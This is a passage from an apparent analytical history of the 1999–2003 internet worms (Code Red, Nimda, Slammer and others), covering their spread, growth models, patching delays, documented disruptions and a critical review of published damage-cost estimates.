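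Code Red spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, then switched to a denial-of-service attack on the White House website for about a week. The corrected version was released on the 19th, so it had only 14 hours to spread before the switch at midnight UTC, or 8 p.m. in Washington. *The Code Red Worm* repeats a CNET figure that each infected computer was due to send about 400 megabytes of useless data. At that rate, 359,000 machines would have sent more than 140 terabytes.

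The attack failed because the worm's author had given it the fixed numerical address of one of the White House's two web servers instead of the site's name. Russell (2001) reported on Bugtraq, an hour and a half after the attack was due to start, that the site's internet provider had apparently blocked that address. The site's name now pointed only to the other server, which was working normally. Nextgov's *White House foils computer worm* (2001) also found that the address had changed. White House officials said only that they had acted on 19 July.

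The attack had a second weakness. Woodfield (2001), writing on a mailing list for network operators, explained that the worm first tried to connect to the address and sent the flood only if a server answered. Moving the site therefore kept it online and also prevented the flood, since the infected computers got no answer at the old address. A worm that looked up the site's name before attacking would have followed it to the new address.

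Infected machines should have stopped spreading the worm at midnight, but some had their clocks set wrong and carried on. CERT/CC warned on 26 July that these machines would restart the outbreak when the new month began. The outbreak restarted on 1 August, and Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day.

### Counting infections with a network telescope

The counts of Code Red infections are much better than the email worm figures, which depended on who chose to call CERT. Moore and Shannon worked at CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and used a network telescope. This is a large block of internet addresses with few or no computers behind it. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so most of the traffic there comes from scanning or other abnormal activity.

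CAIDA had developed the technique to study denial-of-service attacks, as SDSC's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001) describes. Attackers often put random false return addresses on their traffic, and the victim's computer replies to those addresses. Some of the replies reach the telescope, where researchers can count them.

A worm that scans at random also hits the telescope. CAIDA's main block held one in every 256 internet addresses, about 16.8 million. An infected computer made roughly 11 attempts a second, so on average one landed in the block every 23 seconds. To exclude stray traffic, Moore and colleagues counted a machine only if it had tried to contact at least two nonexistent computers.

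The telescope also recorded evidence about the worm's release. The first version's fixed lists included 23 addresses in CAIDA's block, and machines infected with it contacted exactly those 23. The first three machines to contact them were not on the worm's lists, so an existing copy could not have found them by scanning. Someone had probably broken into them and planted the worm. Two appeared to be in the United States, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Atlanta, and the third in Foshan, China. Moore and colleagues found no evidence linking Chinese hackers to the worm, and the telescope data do not support the claim in *The Code Red Worm* that it came from a Chinese university.

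The measurements were incomplete. On the afternoon of 19 July, as the infection rate peaked, a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic to reduce congestion. This cut off the main monitor, and the researchers had to rely on samples recorded by the router. Computers sharing an internet connection also appeared as a single address.

Over longer periods, counting addresses overstated the number of infected computers, because many internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected. Between 2 and 16 August, the telescope recorded two million infected addresses, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Rhodes told Congress at the end of August that Code Red had infected an estimated 975,000 servers. If that estimate came from counting addresses over several weeks, it was probably much too high.

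The infected machines included many ordinary office and home computers. ABC News' *'Code Red' Virus Aims at Whitehouse.gov* (2001) had reported that few individual users were affected because the worm attacked servers. Moore and colleagues found that the number of active infections rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell as people went home. Businesses do not switch off their public web servers at night, so many of these machines were probably desktop computers whose owners did not know IIS was running on them.

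Moore and colleagues concluded that the worm mainly hit home users and small businesses, a somewhat stronger claim than their data support. They could identify the type of only about a fifth of the machines. Nearly all of those had broadband or dial-up connections, and well under one in ten were web or mail servers.

### How fast a scanning worm grows

A scanning worm grows slowly at first, then very quickly, and slows down again once few uninfected targets remain. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this with an equation that epidemiologists also use:

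da/dt = K·a(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1, *t* is the time in hours, and da/dt is how fast that share is growing. *K* is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all of them are still clean.

If there are *N* vulnerable computers, *N·a* of them are infected at a given moment. Each infected computer finds *K* vulnerable computers an hour, but only a share 1 − *a* of these are not yet infected. The number of infected computers therefore grows by *N·a·K*(1 − *a*) an hour, and dividing by *N* gives the equation.

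Staniford and colleagues used the number of scans that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service to estimate that *K* was 1.8 per hour on 19 July. While *a* is tiny, 1 − *a* is almost 1, so growth is exponential and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / *K* hours. For *K* = 1.8, that is 0.693 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours, or about 23 minutes.

Starting from one machine, the worm infects half of all *N* machines in time ln(*N* − 1) / *K*. For 359,000 machines this is 12.8 / 1.8, or about 7.1 hours. Going from half to 90 percent takes only another hour and a quarter. The worm is hard to notice for the first few hours, and little time is left to act once it is obvious to everyone.

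These results match the record well. The corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC, so in the model it reaches half its victims soon after 17:00. Staniford and colleagues' fit to the scan data put that point just before 17:00. The model also predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute, compared with the 2,000 or more that the telescope recorded before its main monitor was cut off.

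In later papers, some of the same researchers put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. At that rate, a single copy would have needed more than 11 hours to reach half of the machines, which is too slow to match the worm's spread on 19 July. A doubling time of 23 minutes fits that day better.

For simplicity, the model assumes that every infected machine works at the same speed, picks its targets completely at random and stays infected, and that nobody installs a patch during the outbreak. It also ignores firewalls.

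*K* depends on the number of vulnerable machines, and halving that number halves *K*. Staniford and colleagues write that the speed of the outbreak depends only on *K* and not on the number of vulnerable machines, but that is true only if *K* stays the same. There are about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, one random attempt in 12,000 finds a target. At 11 attempts a second, an infected machine would find 3.3 targets an hour. The measured rate of 1.8 is lower, perhaps because many machines were slow or had part of their traffic blocked.

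### Code Red II, SirCam and Nimda

Code Red II began to spread on 4 August 2001. It used the same vulnerability as Code Red but was an unrelated program; researchers named it after a piece of text inside it. It installed a back door, a hidden way for anyone who knew about it to take control of the computer later. Unlike Code Red, it did not deface websites or attack the White House. After infecting a machine, it waited a day and then restarted it before beginning to scan, so an administrator who checked the log for the hour when the scanning started would find nothing unusual.

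Restarting the machine did not remove Code Red II. An owner could not know who had used the back door or what they had installed, so Rhodes recommended erasing the disk and reinstalling everything. The worm worked properly only on Windows 2000 and crashed machines running Windows NT.

Code Red II also chose its targets more efficiently. An internet address consists of four numbers, such as 10.9.8.7, and computers in the same organization often share the first one or two. Half of the worm's attempts went to addresses with the same first number as the infected machine, and three-eighths to addresses with the same first two. The remaining eighth went to random addresses across the internet.

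Suppose a company has 50 vulnerable machines among the 65,536 addresses that start with the same two numbers. An attempt within that range has a 1 in 1,300 chance of finding one, about nine times the chance of a random attempt on the whole internet. Local scanning was also dangerous behind a firewall, because a single infected machine that got inside could attack its neighbours without passing through the firewall again.

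SirCam, an email worm that appeared in July 2001, did need a user to open an attachment. It was designed to pick a document from the victim's computer and mail it out with its own code, whereas Melissa had leaked documents only as a side effect of infecting them. SirCam had its own program for sending mail, so it did not need Outlook, and it could also spread through shared folders. It could delete the contents of the disk or fill the remaining space. Rhodes considered SirCam a greater threat to home users than the Code Red worms.

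Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001 and combined the methods of email worms and network worms. AusCERT (2001), Australia's computer emergency team, passed on CERT's list of the five ways it spread:

- It mailed itself to addresses it found on the infected computer.
- It copied itself into folders shared over an office network.
- It altered the pages on infected web servers so that visitors' browsers could download it.
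- It scanned for IIS servers with a flaw that let outsiders reach files and programs outside the website's own folders.
- It looked for back doors left by Code Red II and by an earlier worm, sadmind.

Even by email, Nimda could infect a computer without the user opening the attachment. Many mail programs used Internet Explorer to display messages, and CERT/CC (2001) warned that unpatched versions of the browser ran the attachment as soon as the user opened or previewed the message. Leaving unexpected attachments unopened was no longer enough to protect those users.

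The combination made Nimda hard to keep out. Firewalls let mail through and left the mail server to remove anything harmful, but the server could not detect a worm only minutes old. Once an employee's computer was infected, Nimda could spread from it to the company's shared folders and internal web servers. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Staniford and colleagues saw Nimda's infection attempts rise from almost none to nearly 100 a second within half an hour.

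Klez, an email worm that first appeared in October 2001 and spread most widely in 2002, could also use the same Internet Explorer flaw to run when a user previewed a message. It forged the sender's address, usually with another address it found on the victim's computer, so recipients who tried to warn the sender often wrote to someone whose computer was not infected.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a smaller version for desktop computers. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

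Code Red and Slammer both picked addresses at random, but Slammer did not have to wait for replies. Code Red had to contact an address and get an answer before it could send a copy of itself. Most addresses had no web server, so the hundred tasks it ran on each infected machine spent most of their time waiting. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which a vulnerable database ran on arrival. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its network connection allowed, without checking whether anything was there. Early in the outbreak, infected machines averaged about 4,000 attempts a second each, and the fastest one observed made 26,000.

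A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a *K* of about 4.9 per minute, or 290 per hour, compared with 1.8 per hour for Code Red. The first analysis gives *K* as 7 per minute, but that is the number of doublings per minute. The speed is roughly consistent with the scanning rate. If 75,000 of the 4.3 billion internet addresses are vulnerable, a machine that makes 4,000 attempts a second finds a target about every 14 seconds, which gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds.

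| | Code Red, 19 July 2001 | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers counted | about 359,000 | about 75,000 |
| *K*, new infections per machine per hour | 1.8 | about 290 |
| Doubling time at the start | 23 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| One machine to half of all targets, by the model | 7.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |

The model stopped matching Slammer's spread because the internet could not carry enough traffic. It assumes that every new copy scans as fast as the first, but copies on the same network had to share its connection, and some overloaded networks failed. The worm peaked at 55 million scans a second worldwide, about three minutes after its release. If all 75,000 machines had kept up the early average of 4,000 scans a second each, the total would have been 300 million. The model predicts that Slammer would reach 90 percent of its targets in less than three minutes, but congestion made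 it take longer.

According to the researchers' slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the model fitted for about the first 40 seconds. That is probably counted from when the monitors first detected the worm, because a single copy that doubled every 8.5 seconds would have produced only about 26 copies in 40 seconds, far too few to clog the internet.

Slammer was harder to count than Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes mistakes in the worm's random number generator that confined each copy to scanning a limited set of addresses. Many copies would never contact a particular network telescope, however long they ran. Together, though, the copies covered the internet fairly evenly, so the researchers could still estimate the worldwide scanning rate from a small sample of addresses. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first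 half hour and treated this as a minimum.

Slammer carried no code to delete or steal anything, but its traffic alone put some cash machines out of action. Network operators could easily block it because its packets all went to one numbered port that few other important services used. Many sites did so within an hour. This relieved the congestion but saved almost no computers, since the worm had already infected nearly all its targets. If Slammer had attacked web servers instead, the same block would also have cut people off from websites.

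Moore and colleagues noted that Slammer's speed also put less common software at risk. Attackers had seen little reason to write a scanning worm for a program with fewer than 20,000 copies on the internet, because random scanning would rarely find one. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in less than an hour.

### The patches already existed

In each case Microsoft had published a patch weeks or months before the outbreak.

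| Worm | Patch available | Worm appeared | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, first version | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 24 days |
| Code Red, corrected version | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days |
| Code Red II | 18 June 2001 | 4 August 2001 | 47 days |
| Nimda, web server flaws | by 20 August 2001 | 18 September 2001 | at least 29 days |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | about six months |

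The Code Red dates come from Microsoft's bulletin; Moore and colleagues date the patch eight days later. For Nimda, the table uses a combined patch for IIS. Microsoft included the Code Red fix in it because that flaw was so serious. An administrator who installed the combined patch in late August closed the flaws that Nimda used to break into web servers, but Nimda could still spread in other ways. CU Times' *Fifteen Minutes of Infamy* (2003), an article on how Slammer affected credit unions, reported that many places had not installed the Slammer patch either.

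Publicity about an outbreak did not make people patch quickly. Every day from 24 July 2001, Moore and colleagues checked a random 10,000 of the 359,000 machines that Code Red had infected. Despite the earlier infection and widespread news warnings that the worm would return on 1 August, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July. The share of patched machines rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm had started spreading again.

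Staniford and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines by 1 August, because their estimate of *K* had fallen from 1.8 in July to 0.7. The daily survey may have missed some of this progress, because it could not check machines whose owners had switched off the web server or blocked outside connections. But the worm still infected about 275,000 addresses on 1 August, over three-quarters of the July total, so the survey is probably more accurate.

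Language and location seem to have affected patching. By 14 August, owners had patched 66 percent of the machines surveyed in Britain, 60 percent in the United States, 46 percent in the Netherlands and 39 percent in Japan, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues thought warnings needed to reach non-English speakers more effectively.

Carelessness was only part of the reason computers went unpatched. In *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* (2003), the director of the CERT Coordination Center told a House subcommittee that researchers were finding about 4,000 vulnerabilities a year, or 11 a day. Patches could be difficult to install and sometimes had unexpected side effects, and there were too few skilled administrators. Pethia said it could take months or years for 90 to 95 percent of vulnerable computers to be patched. On 19 July 2001, so many infected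 machines were scanning the internet that Code Red infected many computers while their owners were installing the patch. Microsoft's own networks had the most infected machines at any one time.

Under the growth model, even a good patching effort could fail to stop a worm. If owners had patched half of the 359,000 machines before 19 July, *K* would have fallen to 0.9, and a single copy would have needed about 13 hours to infect half of the rest. If they had patched 90 percent, far fewer machines would have been at risk, and infecting half of those would have taken about two and a half days, which would have given people time to respond.

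Slammer would have left much less time. If owners had patched 90 percent of its 75,000 targets, the worm would have infected half of the remaining 7,500 in about 18 minutes. Patching in advance protected the patched computers and reduced traffic for everyone else. But once Slammer was spreading, no administrator could react fast enough to protect the rest. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms this fast had to work automatically.

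## What the outbreaks disrupted and what they cost

The worms of 1999 to 2003 disabled mail systems, websites and office networks for hours, and sometimes for days. Company statements and official reports document much of this disruption. The financial cost is far less certain, because most of the billion-dollar figures for the period come from two consulting firms that kept their formulas private.

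### Mail, websites and networks

Email worms disrupted organizations mainly through the volume of mail they produced. GAO found that ILOVEYOU hit most US federal agencies in May 2000, along with companies such as AT&T, TWA and Ford. The worm also reached the Washington Post, Dow Jones, ABC News, state governments, school systems and credit unions. Many of the organizations it hit had to take their networks offline for hours.

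Taking a network offline stopped the worm from spreading, but it also stopped ordinary mail, so the defense caused part of the disruption. Outages lasted longer when staff were slower to clean the machines or more cautious about reconnecting them. Two companies with the same number of infected computers could therefore lose very different amounts of working time.

Code Red's planned attack on the White House website failed, so the worm did less damage to websites than its fame suggests. But in August 2001 GAO warned that Code Red, Code Red II and SirCam could all slow the internet.

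### Cash machines, an emergency line and a nuclear plant

In January 2003, Slammer disrupted services that few people thought of as depending on the internet. Two days after the outbreak, Bank of America announced that many customers had been unable to withdraw money from its 13,000 cash machines. Service was back to normal within 48 hours, according to Avasant's *Slammer Worm* (2003), a bulletin by the research firm Computer Economics. New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet* reported that most of the machines were unusable, which is a stronger claim than the bank's announcement supports.

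Some large Canadian banks had the same trouble, according to an Associated Press report that Information Security News circulated. American Express customers could not check their balances online during parts of the weekend. The website of Countrywide Financial, the largest US home lender, was still closed on Monday. The worm also disrupted an emergency call centre outside Seattle that served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments, so dispatchers worked with paper and pencil for hours. Government Technology's *Internet Attack Rattles Assumptions* reported that some of this damage was worse than many experts had thought possible.

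The best-documented case is the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. On the morning of 25 January, Slammer's traffic filled the plant's network and slowed its computers. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the display of the plant's main safety readings, which stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, for just over six hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) describes these losses as a burden on the operators but not a significant event, because the worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor.

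The plant was also shut down at the time. Workers had found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel in February 2002, as CBS News reported, and the reactor had not run since. The safety display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003).

The company's firewall blocked the port that Slammer used, but the worm came in from a consultant's infected server, over a direct line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The plant's computer engineers did not know that Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had warned plants about such connections in an order in February 2002, but the company's information technology staff had dealt with the order without telling the plant's engineers what they had done.

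Other claims about infrastructure have much less evidence behind them. On the second day of Slammer, South Korea's communications minister spoke of a "total internet breakdown". The country did have severe outages, but the phrase was a politician's description, not a measurement. Computer Economics reported that the FBI and security experts thought the worm came from China, because Asian countries complained first and suffered most. That is weak evidence of where it started, because Slammer spread so quickly and randomly.

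A more persistent rumour linked worms to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada. The Blaster worm had begun to spread three days earlier. In early September, OODA Loop (2003) reported that investigators still could not rule out computer problems as a contributing cause, and that control system experts expected a worm to cripple a power station or grid sooner or later. The joint US-Canadian task force later found no evidence that the worms then in circulation had significantly affected the power system. A bug in the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, did contribute to the blackout. FirstEnergy also owned Davis-Besse, which probably made the rumour more believable.

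### How two firms priced the worms

Newspapers most often quoted cost figures from Computer Economics, a California firm, and Mi2g, a British security consultancy. In *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) pieced together the two firms' methods.

Computer Economics collected data from its clients and other organizations, along with surveys of security spending and reports from security companies. It used these to work out standard costs for cleaning up infected machines, lost working time and lost sales. It then used a model to scale the costs up to the whole world.

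Such a calculation depends a lot on its assumptions. Suppose 20 million office workers each lose two hours to an outbreak, and their time is worth $30 an hour. The total is $1.2 billion. If they lose only half an hour each, because they make phone calls or catch up on other work while the mail is down, it falls to $300 million. These numbers are invented, but anyone estimating a worm's damage had to choose figures like them, and outsiders could not check those choices.

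The cost of lost working time is hard to measure. Cashell and colleagues point out that employers pay the same wages whether or not email is working, so the loss is the value of the work staff would have done. Companies may also make up lost sales a few days later. If a company brings forward a planned upgrade after an attack, it is unclear how much of the price to attribute to the worm.

Mi2g drew on a wider range of sources, including personal contacts at banks and insurers, hackers' bulletin boards and anonymous channels to criminal hackers. It then used private algorithms to extend the results to the world economy. Its totals for all digital attacks included interrupted business, stolen data, damaged reputations and falls in share prices. Some of this looks like double counting, since a share price falls partly because investors expect the company to lose business.

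The table, in billions of dollars, combines the CRS comparison with the figures in Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002). SoBig was an email worm that turned infected computers into senders of spam. Bugbear and BadTrans also spread by email.

| Worm | Year given by CRS | Computer Economics, January 2002 | Computer Economics, September 2003 | Mi2g, September 2003 |
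|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | – | 1.10 | 30.91 |
| Slammer | 2003 | – | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Klez | 2002 | – | 0.75 | 14.89 |
| Bugbear | 2002 | – | 0.50 | 2.70 |
| BadTrans | 2002 | – | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Nimda | 2001 | 0.635 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Code Red | 2001 | 2.62 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| SirCam | 2001 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Melissa | 1999 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

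Mi2g's cost estimates for ILOVEYOU ($8.75 billion) and Code Red ($2.62 billion) exactly match those Computer Economics had published in January 2002. Two private formulas applied to different data would be unlikely to produce the same figures for both outbreaks, so one firm probably copied the other, or both used the same source.

The firms' estimates never matched for the later worms, and the gap between them grew much larger. Mi2g's ten estimates add up to about $66 billion and those of Computer Economics to about $19 billion. SoBig and Klez account for 95 percent of the difference. Cashell and colleagues suggest that one firm may have counted several attacks as a single episode. That cannot explain the gap for SoBig, because Computer Economics put the cost of all viruses and worms in 2003 at $12.5 billion, well under half of what Mi2g attributed to SoBig alone.

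Both firms also sold security services, so they had a commercial reason to make the problem look large. And they produced their estimates quickly. Within days of the Slammer outbreak, too soon for anyone to have surveyed the victims, Computer Economics announced that the worm would cost more than $750 million. By September it had raised the figure to $1.25 billion.

Dividing the damage estimates by the number of infected computers gives a rough check on them. For Code Red, $2.62 billion divided by the 359,000 machines infected on 19 July is about $7,300 each. That is a lot for a worm that owners could remove by restarting the computer, even allowing for the disks that some had to erase after Code Red II. For Slammer, the result is at least $14,000 per machine, although much of the harm fell on people whose computers were never infected.

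The cost estimate for ILOVEYOU can't be checked this way because nobody knows how many machines were infected. Dividing it by CERT's figure of 500,000 reported systems would give $17,500 per machine. Using a later press figure of 50 million infections would give $175, which is believable for an afternoon's lost work and some ruined files.

### Surveys and growth rates

The FBI and the Computer Security Institute, a professional association, asked organizations what computer crime had cost them. In 2003, 530 US companies, agencies, hospitals and universities responded. Three-quarters of respondents reported financial losses, but only 47 percent could quantify them. The quantified losses totaled $201.8 million. These figures can't be used to estimate a national total because the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample.

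Victims also had reasons not to report attacks. Cashell and colleagues list falling share prices, lawsuits, lost customers, the risk of inviting further attacks, and technicians' fear of losing their jobs. When the Census Bureau piloted its own survey, fewer than half of the companies replied. The surveys therefore probably underestimated the losses, while the consultancies had an incentive to give high estimates.

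The surveys are more useful for judging growth. Between 1997 and 2003, the cost of attacks doubled according to the survey, roughly quadrupled according to Computer Economics, and rose about a hundredfold according to Mi2g. The three did not measure exactly the same thing, but that hardly explains such a wide gap. Mi2g later put the damage from digital attacks in February 2004 alone at $83 billion.

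Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organization GovAI, use the survey to test the later figures. In a widely used set of estimates that relies heavily on Mi2g, the damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold. If the 1999 estimate is right and costs grew only as fast as in the survey, the major attacks of 2003 cost about $4 billion, not $120 billion. The test is rough, because a survey of volunteers could easily miss the effect of one exceptional worm. Even so, the 2003 estimate is quite possibly thirty times too high.

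### The $80 million for Melissa

The usual estimate of Melissa's cost is about $1.1 billion, but the FBI's is $80 million. Halstead and Righetti cite the gap as an example of how far estimates for one event can differ.

The two figures are compatible. The $80 million comes from David Smith's plea agreement, which put the damage above that amount. Federal sentencing guidelines at the time put all losses above $80 million in the same top bracket, so a more exact figure would not have changed the sentence, and both sides had little reason to work one out. The FBI's number is therefore a minimum, consistent with a true cost of either $100 million or $1 billion.

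Taken as a minimum, though, it is more reliable than the consultancies' figures, because Smith had a strong interest in disputing it. A smaller loss would have meant a lower recommended sentence.

### Adding up the estimates

The fullest collection of estimates is Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), which found 93 estimates in public sources for the cost of 24 large cyber events from 1998 onward. It includes only events that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims, so it leaves out large losses at a single company. Johansmeyer chose $800 million partly because a $1 billion threshold would have removed two events from an already short list.

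Johansmeyer acknowledges that this material is weak. Many of his 20 sources are popular "ten worst viruses" articles, which repeat one another's numbers without citing a source. In an earlier article on a 21-event version of the data, he called information about the methods behind the estimates "virtually non-existent". He hopes other researchers will replace his figures with better ones.

When the estimates for an event were close, he usually took a figure near the average. When they were not, he used his judgment and often favoured Mi2g's estimate. The estimates for Klez clustered around $9 billion and $19 billion, and he chose $18.9 billion because Mi2g's was in the higher cluster. For Nimda, he had two weak sources and used the larger figure. For CIH, or "Chernobyl", his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and called the result "loosely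 ring-fenced guesswork".

His trust in Mi2g seems unwarranted. He suggests that other experts' criticism of the firm may be the best sign of its credibility, but critics had accused it of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. He also calls Mi2g the only expert source on the cost of Klez, but Computer Economics had estimated that cost at $0.75 billion, a twenty-fifth of the figure he chose. The CRS report had printed that estimate in 2004.

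The estimates for SoBig have the same problem. Those in Johansmeyer's collection range only from $30 billion to $37.1 billion, but Halstead and Righetti found figures from $500 million to $30 billion in the record of a single congressional hearing, which Johansmeyer lists among his sources.

Misprints in his tables could also mislead readers. One table lists his chosen figure for Nimda as $1.5 million and another as $1.1 billion, but his text and his inflation-adjusted result both point to $1.5 billion. Melissa's cost is given as $2.3 billion in one place and $1.3 billion elsewhere, and only the lower figure matches his inflation-adjusted one. The subtotals for his four categories of event add up to $378 billion, but the 24 events add up to $356 billion.

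His adjusted figures for the 13 events from 1999 to 2004 total $291 billion. Four email worms make up three-quarters of that: SoBig ($73 billion), MyDoom ($72.8 billion), Klez ($39.6 billion) and ILOVEYOU ($32.3 billion). MyDoom, which appeared in January 2004, used infected computers for denial-of-service attacks on companies including Microsoft.

Most of the total comes from events after 2001. Those he dates to 2003 and 2004 account for 71 percent. He dates Klez to 2001, but it spread mostly in 2002. Moving it to 2002 raises the share after 2001 to 84 percent and leaves $45 billion for Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, SirCam and Nimda combined.

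The total shrinks quickly when lower estimates replace the ones he chose. The next table makes these replacements in steps, using his inflation multipliers and counting Klez in 2002. The figures are in billions of 2025 dollars.

| Estimates used | 1999–2001 | 2002–2004 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Johansmeyer chose | 45 | 246 | 291 |
| The lowest in his collection for each event | 24 | 145 | 169 |
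| The same, with Computer Economics' figures for SoBig and Klez | 24 | 71 | 95 |
| The same, leaving out Yaha, Mimail and Swen | 24 | 14 | 38 |

Yaha, Mimail and Swen, email worms of 2002 and 2003, together add $57 billion, based on one estimate each for Yaha and Mimail and two for Swen. The last row shows how much of the $291 billion depends on a few numbers that nobody can check. It is not an estimate of the true total, because these worms certainly cost something.

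The inflation adjustment also makes the early figures more than a tenth too high. Johansmeyer's multipliers correspond to price rises of 3 percent a year, but US consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year over the period.

Halstead and Righetti write that they would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were too high by "one or more orders of magnitude" (ten times or more). That is likely for SoBig and Klez, given what Computer Economics published at the time. The case is weaker for the worms of 1999 to 2001, because the competing figures for most of them differ by a factor of two or three, although their similarity partly reflects copying. Halstead and Righetti found too little evidence to improve the estimates for the early worms and based their own work on WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017.

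How much the exaggeration matters depends on how the figures are used. Johansmeyer argues that cyber incidents cost far less than natural disasters, which caused losses of $320 billion in 2024 alone. If the cyber estimates are inflated, the real gap is even wider. He also argues that cyber losses have fallen steeply since 2007, but inflated early figures would account for part of that fall. His events from 2005 to 2024 add up to $63 billion, or about $3 billion a year. If the figures for 1999 to 2004 are ten times too high, those years cost about $5 billion each, and the fall is much smaller.

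### What share prices show

Economists have also tried to measure the damage through the stock market. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a fall after an attack gives an estimate of the cost without relying on a consultant's formula. Cashell and colleagues review four such studies.

Cavusoglu and colleagues studied 66 security breaches between 1996 and 2001 and found that the affected companies lost 2.1 percent of their value relative to others. Online-only companies lost 2.8 percent, while makers of security products gained 1.4 percent. Garg and colleagues studied 22 events and found that value fell by an average of 4.5 percent after three days. The fall reached 15 percent when attackers had taken credit card or other financial data. Ettredge and Richardson compared internet companies with others around a series of denial-of-service attacks and found a 5 percent difference.

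Campbell and colleagues found a more limited effect in their study of 43 attacks between 1995 and 2000. Share prices fell significantly only when the attackers had accessed confidential data. Investors apparently did not expect service interruptions to affect long-term profits.

A 2 percent fall meant a loss of about $88 million for the average company on the New York Stock Exchange at the end of 2003. But these were paper losses over a few days, and the studies did not track prices long enough to show whether they recovered. The method is also poorly suited to worms, because it compares a company that was attacked with others that were not, and a worm like ILOVEYOU hit thousands of companies on the same morning. Campbell's result is the most relevant, because most of the worms interrupted work without stealing anything. It suggests that investors would have reacted little to much of the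 disruption.

### A worst case for comparison

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had helped analyze Slammer, estimated what a much more destructive worm could cost the United States. They imagined a government that spent months preparing an attack with zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't patched. The worm would break in through Windows file sharing and use email and web servers to get past firewalls. It would then corrupt files, wipe disks and overwrite the BIOS, as CIH had done. They checked the manuals for seven BIOS systems and two circuit boards, and found that software could overwrite all of them in their default settings.

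Researchers estimated that a worst-case worm would cause $50 billion or more in direct damage, assuming it infected 50 million computers, according to Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*. They supported the infection figure by noting that eight million infected machines had contacted Microsoft for its Blaster removal tool, even though the patch had been out for almost a month before that worm appeared. With somewhat higher assumptions, the estimated damage exceeded $100 billion.

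Unlike the consultancies, Weaver and Paxson published their assumptions, so other people could argue with them. Stuart Staniford, originally a third author, withdrew his name because he thought the estimate was too low. The network engineer Sean Donelan made the opposite objection in *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan 2004), a message to a network operators' mailing list. He noted that some people rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year anyway, and doubted that a worm would add much to a cost they had planned for. That may apply to reinstalling Windows, but not to the lost data or the ruined circuit boards.

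Weaver and Paxson's worst case comes to $50 billion, or $1,000 for each of 50 million computers that lose their files and possibly their hardware. Mi2g attributed $31 billion to SoBig, which sent spam and clogged networks but wiped no disks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mi2g counted the whole world and included indirect losses, which Weaver and Paxson left out as hard to estimate and "often grossly inflated". Even so, a worm that sent spam is unlikely to have cost more than half as much as one that wiped 50 million computers.

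### What can be said with confidence

The disruption was widespread but mostly brief. Companies and government agencies lost email for hours, and Slammer interrupted banking and emergency dispatch for up to two days. At Davis-Besse, it disabled some of the operators' instruments, but the reactor was already shut down and its protection systems kept working. None of these documented cases involved a death or an industrial accident.

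Any estimate between $2 billion and $20 billion is defensible for the cost of the worms from 1999 to 2001. The figures Johansmeyer chose for Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, SirCam and Nimda add up to $21 billion before adjusting for inflation, and the lowest figures he collected add up to $11 billion. If Halstead and Righetti are right that such figures are exaggerated tenfold, the total was closer to $2 billion. ILOVEYOU accounts for most of the total in each case. Even $20 billion over three years would have been less than 0.1% of US output alone. This fits Cashell and colleagues' judgment that attacks up to 2004 had been too limited to affect the wider economy.

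## What Congress was told, 1998 to 2003

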